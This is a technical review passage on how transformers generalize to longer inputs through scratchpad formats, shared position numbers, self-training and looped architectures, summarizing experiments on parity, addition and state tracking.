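Even if a model finds every input symbol, it may have trouble with an unfamiliar number of steps. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, isolated this problem with graphs that always had 24 nodes. The model had to write out the path from one node to decide whether it was connected to another. The path took six steps in training and twelve in the test. A model with an ordinary scratchpad failed the test, even though the input was no longer than in training.

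Their solution, the inductive scratchpad, lets the model attend only to the question and the previous state while it writes a new one. The position numbers also restart for each new state, so the model's input at the twentieth step has the same form as at the second. With this scratchpad, the model solved the twelve-step graphs.

For parity, Abbe and colleagues also had to keep the input positions familiar to the model, so they spread each string over 60 slots and left random slots blank. With eight slots numbered from 0 to 7, the string 1011 might appear as `_1_01__1`. For each bit, the model writes a state containing a pointer to the bit's slot, the bit itself and the running parity.

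| State | Bit | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|
| [1]1,1 | The 1 in slot 1 | Odd |
| [3]0,1 | The 0 in slot 3 | Odd |
| [4]1,0 | The 1 in slot 4 | Even |
| [7]1,1 | The 1 in slot 7 | Odd |
| [8]_,1 | None left | Odd, the answer |

The training strings had at most 30 bits, but those bits could be in any of the 60 slots, so training covered every pointer the model would need. The model did well on 50-bit strings. At 55 bits, the results depended on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The model cannot handle more than 60 bits because it has no pointer for a 61st.

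Abbe and colleagues devised two versions of the scratchpad for addition. The first again uses random blanks and pointers, and it let models generalize from 10 digits to 18. The second puts random characters in front of both numbers, as in `fs$46+ih$98`, and rotates the two strings one place to the right at each step, so that the digits to add are always at the end of their strings, as in Nye and colleagues' format. With this version, models trained on numbers with up to four digits could add numbers with 26 digits, or 30 with some seeds.

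### Shared position numbers

The designs so far change the text, whereas position coupling changes only the position numbers that the model receives with each token. Two groups developed the idea independently in 2024. Cho, Cha and colleagues combined it with scratchpads in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024). Each state written in the scratchpad gets the same position number as its input bit.

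| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | = | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The equals sign has number 1 and the first bit has number 2, so after the equals sign the model needs the bit numbered one higher than the current token. The same holds after each written state. The distance to the needed bit, which grew with the input in Anil and colleagues' experiments, is now always one.

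During training, Cho and colleagues shift all the position numbers in an example by a random amount, so that the model also learns to use the high numbers that would otherwise appear only in longer inputs. They have to set the highest number in advance, which again limits how long the test inputs can be.

Without a scratchpad, models using any of three common position encodings did no better than chance on strings slightly longer than those in training. With the scratchpad, two of the three encodings gave good results up to 35 bits. Combining the scratchpad with shared position numbers gave nearly perfect answers up to 100 bits.

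The same group extended the method to sums of many numbers. The scratchpad lists the running totals with their digits reversed, so 57 + 48 + 96 becomes `057+048+096=000>750>501>102`. Each token has two position numbers. One marks the digit's place value, and the other links each number in the sum to the running total the model adds it to. For example, 048 shares its second position number with 750, the reversed total 57. To write a digit of a total, the model only has to add one digit of the previous total, one digit of the next number and a carry.

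Cho and colleagues trained a six-layer model on sums of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. On sums of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each, the median run got at least 90% of the answers exactly right. Models with the same scratchpad but ordinary position information failed completely on sums of 13 numbers with 13 digits each. A multiplication model with a similar design, which uses three position numbers per token, trained on ten-digit factors and reached at least 78% accuracy when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits.

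### Copying what remains

Another way to keep the next symbol close is to rewrite the problem at every step. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), Kaiying Hou and colleagues proposed a general version of this, in which the scratchpad imitates a Turing machine. Each step copies the tape with a small change, so the approach can be applied to any algorithm. They reported length generalization on addition, multiplication and randomly generated Turing machines.

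A simple scratchpad in this spirit for 1011 would write the current state followed by the bits still to come.

`0:1011 → 1:011 → 1:11 → 0:1 → 1:`

The next bit is always right beside the state, but the text grows with the square of the input length. For a string of 100 bits, the model would write about 5,000 bits.

The model also has to copy long strings correctly, which is hard to learn. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to copy sequences of up to 40 tokens could copy 50 tokens perfectly if no token occurred twice. In that case, the model can find its last output token in the input and write the token that follows it. When the sequences contained only two symbols, as bit strings do, the models failed at longer lengths. Copying therefore poses its own lookup problem, which still requires suitable position information.

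The addition experiments covered very different ranges.

| Design | Largest numbers in training | Largest numbers solved |
|---|---|---|
| Written carries (Nye and colleagues) | 8 digits | 9 or 10 digits, only in large models |
| Index hints, reversed answer (Zhou and colleagues) | Just over 40 digits | 50 digits in most runs |
| Pointers and blanks (Abbe and colleagues) | 10 digits | 18 digits |
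| Rotated numbers (Abbe and colleagues) | 4 digits | 26 digits |
| Shared position numbers (Cho and colleagues) | 10 numbers of 10 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits |

These figures can't be used to rank the designs, because the models differ in size and the researchers used different test data and standards of success. For example, Zhou and colleagues required a perfectly correct 50-digit answer on the hardest carries, whereas Abbe and colleagues report the median over ten seeds on random numbers.

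### Simple steps or short scratchpads

A shorter scratchpad leaves fewer chances for error, but each step has to do more. Golowich and colleagues tested which effect is stronger by having a model write only every k-th running parity. For the input 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1 if k is 1, and 1, 1 if k is 2. Each parity it writes depends on the previous one and k new bits, or k + 1 earlier tokens in total.

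They compared values of k from 1 to 4 and gave the model shared position numbers in every case. The input and scratchpad together had 10 to 40 tokens in training and up to 200 in the test. An answer counted as correct only if every written token was right, which should favour shorter scratchpads. All four versions were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but on longer inputs the versions with smaller k did better, even though they wrote up to four times as many tokens.

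The number of tokens each step depends on thus mattered more than output length. The experiment does not show exactly why, because as k rises from 1 to 4, attention has to find more bits and the rule for combining them also grows, from a table with four rows to one with 32.

Another of their experiments used no scratchpad. A marker before each bit showed whether it was relevant, and the model had to give the parity of the relevant bits. After training on sequences of up to 50 tokens with at most eight relevant bits, it was nearly perfect on sequences of 500 tokens, as long as no more than eight bits were relevant. With more relevant bits, accuracy dropped quickly, even at the training lengths. A model that counts the relevant 1s and has memorized which counts are odd would behave this way.

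Golowich and colleagues found that a full scratchpad was not enough on its own either. When they removed the shared position numbers, accuracy on longer strings fell sharply.

### Training on the model's own longer solutions

Self-training can extend a model's range without a new format, as Huang, Wen and colleagues showed for state tracking. In 2025, Nayoung Lee and colleagues applied self-training to arithmetic, string manipulation and mazes in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. In each round, the model trains on its own solutions to slightly harder problems. A standard transformer trained this way went from adding 10-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers, with no sign that progress was levelling off.

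The method relies on a model often being right just beyond its training range, even if it fails at twice the length. If each round adds one digit, going from 10 digits to 100 takes 90 rounds. Mistakes can accumulate, because every wrong solution becomes a wrong training target. Lee and colleagues therefore filtered out solutions that were probably wrong, and in some tasks this made the range grow exponentially from round to round.

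Self-training requires less knowledge of the algorithm than designing a scratchpad does, but people still have to decide how much harder each round should be and which solutions to discard. Each round trains the model on the next length, so the final model has seen examples of nearly every length it can solve. Its success at 100 digits therefore does not show that it could have gone from 10 to 100 in one step.

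### When written steps hurt

Some scratchpads make a task harder. Zhou and colleagues trained models to name the most frequent symbol in a sequence, a task on which transformers generalize well without a scratchpad because attention can compare the counts in parallel. Even models trained on sequences of at most ten symbols reached a median accuracy of 50% at length 60.

The researchers then added a scratchpad that would seem natural to a person but requires a longer RASP-L program than the task itself. The models learned more slowly and did worse on longer inputs. They made errors in the steps and gave the right final answer less often. A version that did not require sorting the symbols had a similar effect. Writing steps helps only if each step is easier for a transformer than the original question.

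Writing out steps can also lower accuracy when there is too little training data. Nye and colleagues trained a model with 137 billion parameters to predict the output of Python programs. The scratchpad version wrote out each executed line and the values of the variables. On simple artificial programs, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 20% to 41.5%. On programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, the scratchpad model got 5% right, compared with 10% for the model that answered directly. The scratchpad helped on such programs only after the researchers added more training traces.

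*Boule or Baguette?* (2026) examines the effect of reasoning traces in propositional logic, using more than 23 million statements with their proofs. The researchers trained models on statements with short proofs and tested them on statements that need longer ones. Traces helped on broad, shallow problem sets, which have many different examples with few steps each. On narrow, deep sets, which have fewer examples with many steps each, models with traces did worse than models that answered directly. An advantage on short problems may therefore not carry over to much longer ones.

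### How much of the rule the designer supplies

A general rule for parity requires knowing that a running state is enough, in what order to read the bits, how to find the next bit, how each bit changes the state, and when to stop. In Cho and colleagues' design, people supply most of this. The scratchpad sets out the running states in order, and the position numbers match each bit to its state. The model still has to learn to look one position number ahead and apply a table with four rows. For adding two numbers, the table has 200 rows, one for each combination of two digits and a carry.

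These experiments show that a transformer can learn a single step from short examples and keep applying it on much longer inputs. They provide little evidence that it could work out by itself how to break the task into steps. Abbe and colleagues argue that it usually could not. They conjecture that giving the model space for a scratchpad does not help if the training data contain only final answers and the answer depends on many input tokens together. They prove this for one version of their graph task, under simplifying assumptions about the network and its training.

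A designer's help can reveal part of the solution. This happened in a task that Golowich and colleagues studied, where a model follows a chain of variable assignments, such as x ← y and y ← z, among many irrelevant ones. In parity, the shared position numbers depend only on the length of the input, so they reveal nothing about the bits. In the assignment task, however, the position number of the next step shows where the next assignment is, which the model is supposed to find itself. The researchers call supplying the correct number "cheating".

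They instead trained the model to predict the next position number along with the next token. The model then reads back its own prediction, so it has to do the search itself. For chains of two to five assignments, this version worked on inputs up to three times as long as those in training. The longer inputs contained more irrelevant chains, but the chain the model had to follow did not get longer.

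Designing steps by hand also does not scale to many tasks, as Nye and colleagues pointed out in 2021. In their Python experiments, they got the steps by running the programs, but this only works when a program for the task already exists. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey from September 2026, still notes that scratchpads often depend on careful prompts or supervision.

Even when people supply the steps, a model may not learn them in the intended order. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers to add four three-digit numbers. Without a scratchpad, training took about 60,000 iterations. A scratchpad that grouped the digits by place value cut this to 10,000, and one that also wrote out the total for each place cut it to 1,000. The usual algorithm starts with the units, because the higher digits depend on the carry from the units. The models did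 not learn the digits in that order with either scratchpad.

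## Looped transformers that run longer on longer problems

With a looped transformer, nobody has to design a text format for the intermediate steps. But the shared block has to keep working when it runs for far more passes than it did in training, and the model or its user has to choose the number of passes.

Many designs feed the original input back in at every pass. If e stands for the input vectors and F for the shared block, the hidden states after pass k are

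hₖ = F(hₖ₋₁ + e).

Some models join the two sets of vectors and mix them with a learned matrix instead of adding them. Researchers call this recall or input injection.

### Early looped models

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea of looping a transformer block in *Universal Transformers*. Each pass added vectors encoding each symbol's position and the pass number, but did not feed the input in again. They trained models to copy, reverse and add strings of 40 digits, then tested them on strings of 400. Sharing weights across passes helped, but it did not produce a general rule. On copying, the looped model got 91% of the digits right, against 53% for an ordinary transformer, but only 35% of the complete strings. On addition, it got 2% of the complete answers right, and the ordinary transformer got none.

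In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) showed that a network can solve larger problems if it runs for longer. They repeated one block of layers in a convolutional network, where each layer combines neighbouring positions. One task was to output the running parity at every position. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved between 25% and 35% of 40-bit strings with the same number of passes through the block as in training, and more than 90% with extra passes. Networks of similar depth with separate weights in each layer solved fewer than a quarter. The output bits settled from left to right, as they would if the network applied the transition table to one symbol after another.

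The target in this task lists the parity at every position, so it contains all the intermediate states, but it does not specify which pass should produce each one.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that such networks failed on much longer strings, solving none of 512 bits. Accuracy on easier problems also collapsed if the passes continued for too long, which they called overthinking. To address these problems, they added recall and a training method that runs the network for a random number of passes, treats the result as a new starting point, and trains the network to reach the answer after a further random number of passes. The network therefore cannot rely on the pass number.

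With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings with at most 30 passes solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 passes. Thirty passes would not have been enough, because information in these networks moves only about five positions per pass. Networks without recall solved at most a handful of the long strings. The new training method roughly halved the number of passes needed.

### Settling on an answer

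Once the networks with recall had found the answer, further passes hardly changed it. A state that the block maps to itself is called a fixed point. Running parity suits this kind of solution because each output bit must equal the XOR of its own input bit and the output bit to its left. When every bit satisfies this rule, an update that enforces it changes nothing. The update needs the original input bits, which recall supplies. Bansal and colleagues also replaced the hidden states of a network solving one maze with those from another. With recall, the network returned to the solution of the maze it was given.

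A calculation with a single number shows how recall keeps the result dependent on the input. If each pass only halves the current value, an input of 3 gives 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, approaching 0, as any other input would. If each pass also adds the original input after halving, the values are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6, which is twice the input.

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves a general version of this. Without recall, nearly every setting of the weights gives the network only isolated fixed points, so the input can only select one answer from a list determined by the weights. Near a stable fixed point, the effect of a small change in the input also fades exponentially with the number of passes. With recall, the fixed point can move smoothly as the input changes.

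Labovich trained one-layer looped transformers on 32-bit running-parity problems and tested them on 512-bit ones. The best networks with recall solved practically all of the longer problems, while networks without recall solved none. Normalizing the hidden states after every pass made it easier to reach a stable fixed point and raised the best accuracy on hard problems by 13 percentage points in sudoku and 4.5 in chess.

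Labovich calls these conditions necessary but not sufficient. They describe behavior near a fixed point, so they don't guarantee that the network reaches one, or that the one it reaches is the right answer. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) lists several other recent ways to keep a loop stable, such as adding a training penalty or shrinking the part of the state that carries over from pass to pass.

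### Repeating a RASP-L program

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) asked which tasks a looped transformer should be able to learn at every length. They started from RASP-L, the small programming language used in Zhou and colleagues' conjecture. RASP-L programs cannot contain loops, but an n-RASP-L program repeats one RASP-L program T(n) times on an input of length n, where T is a fixed function. Other RASP-L programs may prepare the input before the loop and process the result after it.

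For parity, T(n) = n, and the repeated program is the shift and XOR from the earlier example with 1011. Copying n symbols also takes n repetitions, each shifting the row by one place.

Adding two n-digit binary numbers takes n + 1 repetitions. In each repetition, XOR adds each column without carries, and AND marks the columns that produce a carry. The carries then have to move one column towards the higher digits. For 11 + 01 (3 + 1 in binary), the rows develop as follows.

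| Pass | Two rows to add | XOR | AND, moved one column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 011 and 001 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 010 and 010 | 000 | 100 |
| 3 | 000 and 100 | 100 | 000 |

After three passes no carries remain, and the answer is binary 100, which is 4. The actual program shifts the XOR row to the right instead of moving the carries to the left. This lines up the two rows in the same way, and a transformer whose attention reads only earlier positions can perform this shift.

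### Training on final answers with a known number of passes

Fan and colleagues trained their models on the input, the final answer and the number of passes, but no intermediate states. The looped block was a small GPT-2-style decoder without position information, and it received the input again at each pass. After the last pass, the model produced all the answer tokens at once. Training began with the shortest inputs and went up to lengths just below 20. The models made n passes on addition too, although the researchers' own program for it needs n + 1.

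They compared this model with three that predict one token at a time. One was an ordinary transformer 20 times as deep as the looped block. The second added pause tokens, which carry no content but give the model more room to compute. The third repeated a shared block 20 times, whatever the input's length.

The looped model was nearly perfect on parity beyond 40 bits. On addition and copying, it was almost perfect ten symbols past the longest training inputs, where the ordinary transformer failed. Repeating a block 20 times helped on addition, copying and multiplication, but less than matching the number of passes to the input. Models that produced the whole answer at once without a loop also did worse than the looped model. Removing the re-added input generally lowered accuracy on longer inputs, most clearly on addition.

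For these results, Fan and colleagues set the number of passes at test time to the correct value. They also tried a rule that doesn't require knowing this value. They ran the model up to a maximum number of passes and chose the pass at which it assigned the highest probability to its own answer. When they chose one pass for a whole test set of inputs of the same length, accuracy was nearly perfect. When they chose a pass for each input separately, the rule worked almost as well on addition, copying and multiplication, where the answer stayed the same for some passes after the model had found it. It worked less well on tasks where the answer kept changing.

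### What the number of passes gives away

Setting T(n) = n reveals a good deal about the solution, because it implies that the task splits into equal steps, one per symbol. The model must finish a six-bit string after six passes and a seven-bit string after seven, so each extra bit has to add one pass. The designer of a scratchpad supplies similar information in much more detail.

The short training inputs probably matter too. A one-bit string takes only one pass, so its final answer is a direct target for a single step, and a two-bit string adds just one more step. This may help explain why Fan and colleagues' models learned parity from final answers, while the repeated layer in Kim and Suzuki's experiments did not. Kim and Suzuki trained their layer only on problems that took 31 passes, and it also had to learn which input bits counted toward the parity.

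Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, object that in realistic problems the required number of passes cannot be inferred from the length of the input. In mathematics or programming, for example, a short question can need a long solution.

### A target for every pass

*PAR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing intermediate targets. Its method, progress-aligned recurrence, trains pass k to predict the state after the first k operations. Suppose three boxes hold an apple, a book and a cup, and the question is what box 2 contains after three swaps.

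| Pass | Swap | Boxes afterwards | Target for box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boxes 1 and 2 | Book, apple, cup | Apple |
| 2 | Boxes 2 and 3 | Book, cup, apple | Cup |
| 3 | Boxes 1 and 2 | Cup, book, apple | Book |

Wang and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with 24 layers, and looped the middle eight. The first eight layers run once to encode the input, and the last eight can produce an answer from the hidden states after any pass through the loop. A learned matrix combines the encoded input with the current hidden states before each pass. At the start of training, this matrix gives no weight to the encoded input, so a single pass gives the same result as the original model.

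The second part of the method rescales every token's hidden state after each pass to the size it had after the first pass. Without this rescaling, a hidden state that grew by only 1% per pass would be about 160 times as large after 512 passes, far larger than any the block received in training.

The main test used S5 with five boxes. Each move either swapped two boxes or changed nothing, and an answer counted as correct only if all five boxes were right. After training on sequences of at most 32 moves, the model, using one pass per move, averaged 99.5% accuracy at 256 moves and 95.5% at 512. The Recurrent Looped Transformer, the best earlier looped model on this task, had reached 97.3% and 55.7%.

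### Both the targets and the rescaling matter

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on S5 problems with a question about one box, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They trained on up to 16 moves and tested on up to 256. The range in the table is the number of moves at which accuracy first drops below 60%, divided by the training maximum of 16. Because testing stopped at 256 moves, the highest measurable range was 16.

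| Training target | Rescaling | Range | Accuracy at 256 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer at every pass | Yes | About 2 | 21% |
| Final answer after the last pass | No | 1.5 | 15% |
| Final answer after the last pass | Yes | Under 1 to 8, depending on the seed | 19% to 36% |
| State after k moves at pass k | No | 1.8 | 20% |
| State after k moves at pass k | Yes | 16 | 99% to 100% |

The second row follows Fan and colleagues' training method, so training with a known number of passes was not enough here. The first row follows *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026). Asking for the final answer at every pass rewards the model for guessing before it has had time to compute, and Chen had already found that this weakens performance on harder problems.

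More layers did not help either. A 48-layer model without a loop, trained on the same data, had a range of only 1.8.

Learning a shortcut first can block a model from learning the general rule. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to solve A5 problems of up to 16 moves in a single pass, then tried to teach it progress-aligned recurrence. The model kept its one-pass solution and failed on problems slightly longer than those in training. When they started from the original pretrained model, both runs reached the maximum range.

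The method suits tasks with a natural order of steps. A model trained to follow chains of at most eight table look-ups succeeded on chains of nearly 50, and a variant reached 94% accuracy on chains of 64. But no version went beyond 3.5 times the training range on graph reachability, the task of deciding whether a path leads from one node to another. An algorithm for that task can explore many paths in parallel, so pass k has no single correct state.

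### The comparison with written steps

Wang and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model to write out the full state after every move. It solved 100% of the problems with 32 moves, 35.6% with 64, 3.1% with 128, and 0.8% with 512, which is the guessing rate.

The model was perfect within the training range and then failed quickly, as Anil and colleagues' models did when they could no longer find the next input bit. The drop is too sudden to come from rare errors accumulating at a steady rate. If the error rate per step were constant, 35.6% accuracy at 64 moves would imply about 60% at 32 and 13% at 128.

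The same lookup problem could well arise here. There are only 11 different moves, so each occurs about 46 times on average in a list of 512, and the model cannot identify the next one by its content. Wang and colleagues describe the format only as a full record of the states, and mention no labels, pointers, shared position numbers or other device for keeping track of the place in the list. In the scratchpad experiments, models often worked on longer inputs only when they had such a device.

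The two methods used the same pretrained model, data and number of training steps, and both learned from correct intermediate states. The gap of 95 percentage points therefore shows that a loop adapted to long problems can do far better than ordinary written steps. It does not show that loops beat a scratchpad also adapted to length. Testing that would require an experiment with a well-designed scratchpad format on the same model.

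### Learning the intermediate states from shorter problems

Step targets are easy to generate for swaps but hard to get for most real tasks, so Wang and colleagues tried a version that uses only final answers. The first ten moves of a 30-move problem form a complete problem, and its answer is the correct target for pass 10. A teacher, which is either the current model or an average of its recent versions, predicts the answer to this shorter problem. The model learns to match that prediction at pass 10 of the full problem.

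On S5 questions about one box, the best setup reached 85% accuracy at 256 moves after training on 16. The choice of teacher made a large difference, and two of the five setups did not reach six times the training length.

On the harder test with all five boxes, the accuracy of the first models without step labels fell to between 0% and 5.5% at 512 moves. The main cause seems to have been unfamiliar position numbers. A short extra round of training multiplied the position numbers by random factors of up to eight, so that the model learned to handle large ones. Accuracy at 512 moves then rose to 99.7% for two of the starting models, 65.5% for a third and 26.7% for a fourth.

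This version still relies on knowledge about the task. The designer has to know where each operation ends, that every shortened problem is valid, and that one pass should handle one operation.

Results also varied widely with the random seed, even with step labels. In one set of six runs, five scored above 99% at 512 moves and the sixth scored 59.9%. For each size of Qwen2.5 model, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the best of three seeds scored 100% on 256-move questions about one box, but the averages ranged from 58% to 81%. No average exceeded 53% for the newer Qwen3 models. Training can find the general rule, but not reliably, and using larger models has not fixed this.

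### Deciding when to stop

The Universal Transformer could learn when to stop, using a method called adaptive computation time. At each pass, the model computes a stopping probability for every position. Once a position's probabilities add up to a set threshold, its state stays fixed while the other positions continue. On reading questions that required one, two or three facts, Dehghani and colleagues' model averaged 2.3, 3.1 and 3.8 passes, respectively.

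Such a rule also has to generalize to harder problems. Chen found that the number of passes barely increased when problems needed more, and that accuracy on graph reachability fell to chance from eight steps onwards. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) reports that later versions of the architecture often left the mechanism out. One technical problem is that the training signal that penalizes computation is biased, because it flows back only through the last pass. A later method, PonderNet, removes this bias.

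Another approach stops the loop when the model's output no longer changes much. Kohli and colleagues found that this often stopped the loop too early, because the output could stay nearly constant while the probabilities were still spread over many answers. They therefore also required the probabilities to be concentrated on a few answers. With both conditions, the number of passes followed the problem's difficulty more closely.

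Wang and colleagues trained the model's existing output layer to output "Yes" if all the operations are finished and "No" otherwise. A single "Yes" was unreliable over hundreds of passes, so they take the answer from the first pass that outputs "Yes" and begins a window of eight passes in which at least six output "Yes". At 512 moves, this rule scored 92.9%, compared with 93.2% when the same models were given the correct number of passes. Stopping at the first "Yes" scored 77.8%, and requiring eight in a row scored 90.3%.

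The rule has to go back to the earlier answer because the hidden states do not stay correct. At 512 moves, accuracy fell to almost zero within a few passes of the right stopping point, whereas Bansal and colleagues' networks could keep running without harming their answers. Progress-aligned recurrence trains the block to move to a new state at every pass, so the final state is not naturally a fixed point. When Wang and colleagues trained models to hold the final answer during extra passes, accuracy at 512 moves dropped below 1%. A variant with random numbers of passes and stretched position numbers averaged 77%, but its results varied even more between seeds.

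### How far extra passes help

Kohli and colleagues studied overthinking with facts stored in a model's weights. They trained small looped transformers on an artificial network of 200 entities, then asked them to follow a chain of relations, such as the employer of a given person's sister, without writing down the entities along the way. Each relation in the chain is one hop.

A model trained with six passes on chains of up to 12 hops reached 14 hops when it ran more passes at test time. A model trained with eight passes reached 19. Models trained with a random number of passes, up to eight, also reached 19 on the same data, and they could learn longer chains during training. Without extra passes at test time, none of the models went much beyond the chain lengths they were trained on.

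With extra passes, the correct answer's lead over its closest alternative grew, peaked and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so the most difficult questions could tolerate the fewest extra passes. Training with a random number of passes slowed the decline. Re-adding the input (recall) stopped the decline in Bansal and colleagues' experiments but not here, which fits Labovich's view that recall is not sufficient.

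*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why a looped transformer can fail with too many passes as well as too few. It analyzes a simplified model that has attention but no feed-forward part, and whose task is to determine which nodes of a graph are connected. Each pass triples the distance information has travelled along the edges, so after t passes it has travelled 3ᵗ steps. One model trained with three passes on paths of four nodes solved paths of 16 nodes with six passes. It missed connections with fewer passes and reported false ones with more.

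The lower end depends on the graph, because information needs time to spread evenly along a long path. Training sets the upper end. After the number of passes used in training, information has not spread completely, which leaves some error in the output. The model can reduce its average error by slightly shrinking the part of its output that depends on the graph and moving towards an output that treats all pairs of nodes alike.

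This bias does little harm at first but compounds quickly. Suppose training with three passes leaves the graph-dependent part at 90% of its full strength. Six passes raise 0.9 to the 28th power, which leaves about 5%. Seven passes raise 0.9 to the 84th power, which leaves about 0.01%, and the model then treats all nodes as connected. Training with more passes reduces the bias and widens the useful range, but can slow training.

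### Loops in larger language models

General language models bring further difficulties, since their training text has no known number of steps. In *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a six-layer block became harder to train as the number of passes rose from six to nine, and that training collapsed at 12. The gradients fluctuated strongly and the hidden states kept growing, even though every layer normalized its vectors. Instead of feeding the result of each pass only into the first layer of the next, the researchers let every layer use it to direct its attention. The changed models trained stably with 12 passes. At test time they improved as the number of passes approached the number used in training, but the researchers leave gains beyond that point to future work.

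In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained language models at Meta with up to a billion parameters, and used up to 32 passes in the smallest ones. Increasing the number of passes to as many as 16 generally improved text prediction, but each increase helped less than the last, and at 32 passes some models got worse or became unstable. Small corrections to the shared weights, different for each pass, improved the results slightly with two passes and clearly with four or eight.

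So for ordinary text, it can help for the passes to differ. But a model with such corrections has learned none for passes beyond those in training, so it cannot simply run longer on a longer problem.

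## What a looped transformer computes in each pass

A looped transformer uses the same weights in every pass, but it can take a different step each time because the hidden states that enter the block change. For example, the looped processor that Giannou and colleagues constructed can carry out a different instruction in each pass. Researchers have to look inside a trained model to find out what it does.

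### One node or two per pass

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained small looped transformers on walks through a graph. Every node has one arrow leading out and one leading in. The input lists the arrows and a start node, and the model has to output the node eight arrows further on. Some models made eight passes through the shared two-layer block, and others made six. Training used only the final answer.

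To follow the walk, the researchers applied the model's output layer after every pass, not just the last. This technique, called the logit lens, turns each intermediate hidden state into predictions over the model's vocabulary.

In one of the eight-pass walks, the decoded position mostly moved one node per pass. In another, it mostly moved two, and a two-layer block has room for two look-ups. One node per pass would have been too slow for the six-pass models, and their speed varied along the way. Once the walks reached the right node, they stayed there during extra passes. The same weights can therefore advance a walk by one node, by two, or not at all.

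Training on final answers does not favor any one speed, whereas progress-aligned recurrence fixes the speed by giving every pass its own target. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) also attributes the mechanism a model learns to training pressure, not to recurrence itself. It identifies the mechanism by whether the number of passes before the answer settles stays flat as the input gets longer, grows with the logarithm of the input's length, or grows in proportion to it. Composing transition functions in pairs would give logarithmic growth, and applying the transition table to one symbol per pass would give proportional growth.

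Even models trained to make exactly one pass per symbol may not keep to that rate on longer inputs. Wu and colleagues trained three models on the parity of up to 20 bits, with as many passes as bits. As the strings grew longer, the passes that gave correct answers moved further from the intended one. For every additional 100 bits, they came almost one pass earlier in one model and about 0.6 and 1.3 passes later in the other two. A drift of 1% is too small to notice at 20 bits, but at 400 bits it means reading the answer about four passes too early or too late.

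### Two ways to carry a state

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) traced how small looped transformers handle inputs longer than those in training. They used three tasks in which a model starts from a given state and applies a list of operations.

- In polynomial iteration, each operation multiplies the current number by a given multiplier, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus.
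- In finite-state composition, each operation looks up the next state in one of several random tables. Some tables are permutations, and others send several states to the same one.
- In graph traversal, the states are 100 entities and each operation is a relation that leads from one entity to another. All the relations are permutations.

All three are state-tracking tasks in which each operation is an input symbol. The models learned from final answers alone. They had a block of three layers and no position information, and for graph traversal, they trained on at most 11 relations.

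The researchers compared two existing ways of building and training the loop, one from Fan and colleagues and one from Kohli and colleagues.

| | Matched loop | Decoupled loop |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in training | One per input token | A random number from 2 to 8 |
| Original input | Added again before every pass | Enters only once |
| Place where the answer appears | A marker after the input | A blank position at the end |

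The two loops also differ in normalization and other details, so the comparison cannot show which feature causes a difference in behavior.

Suppose the input is "Ann, manager, neighbour, doctor". Ann's manager is Bea, Bea's neighbour is Carl, and Carl's doctor is Dora. In the matched loop, the answer position holds Bea after the first pass, Carl after the second and Dora after the third. Attention from this position moves along the input, from "manager" to "neighbour" to "doctor". In the decoupled loop, the states appear along the input, first Bea at the position of "manager", then Carl at "neighbour" and finally Dora at "doctor".

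### Testing what the states do

The logit lens can show that a hidden state contains Carl, but not that the model uses this information. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching. They copy an internal vector from one run of a model into another, let the second run continue, and check whether its output changes as expected from the copied content.

For the matched loop, Liang and colleagues replaced the vector at the answer position with the one from a different walk. Suppose the original vector held Carl, the new one holds Eve, and the next relation in the original walk is "doctor". The model should then name Eve's doctor. In walks with 19 relations, it did this in every case at the fifth step and in 95.2% of cases at the fourteenth, which is beyond the training range.

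The relations' vectors encode how far the walk has got. When the researchers replaced the vector of the relation due next with the one it would normally have two passes later, the model skipped that relation as if it had already been used. Accuracy at the fourteenth step fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. They then added the average difference between "due" and "used" vectors, measured on relations 5 to 11, and accuracy returned to 93.8%. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

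Attention between neighbouring relations moves this marker along. When the researchers blocked that attention beyond the eleventh relation, average accuracy on the later steps dropped from 84.0% to 0.6%. The procedure resembles the looped parity example, except that the marker moves along a fixed row instead of the row moving past a fixed position. Matched loops trained on polynomial iteration, finite-state composition and another graph were organized in the same general way but used different attention heads. So for these models, it is roughly right to infer that each pass performs the same step because it uses the same weights, within a limited range of lengths.

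The front of the decoupled loop moves less regularly, by one or two positions per pass. On inputs with 14 relations, the logit lens still gave the correct twelfth and thirteenth entities peak probabilities of at least 0.9. To test whether the model uses these entities, Liang and colleagues took a second walk with the same relations but a different start, and copied its fifth entity into the original walk. The final answer then followed the second walk in 73.4% of cases, compared with 85.9% accuracy for the unchanged model.

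### A state can be decodable but no longer usable

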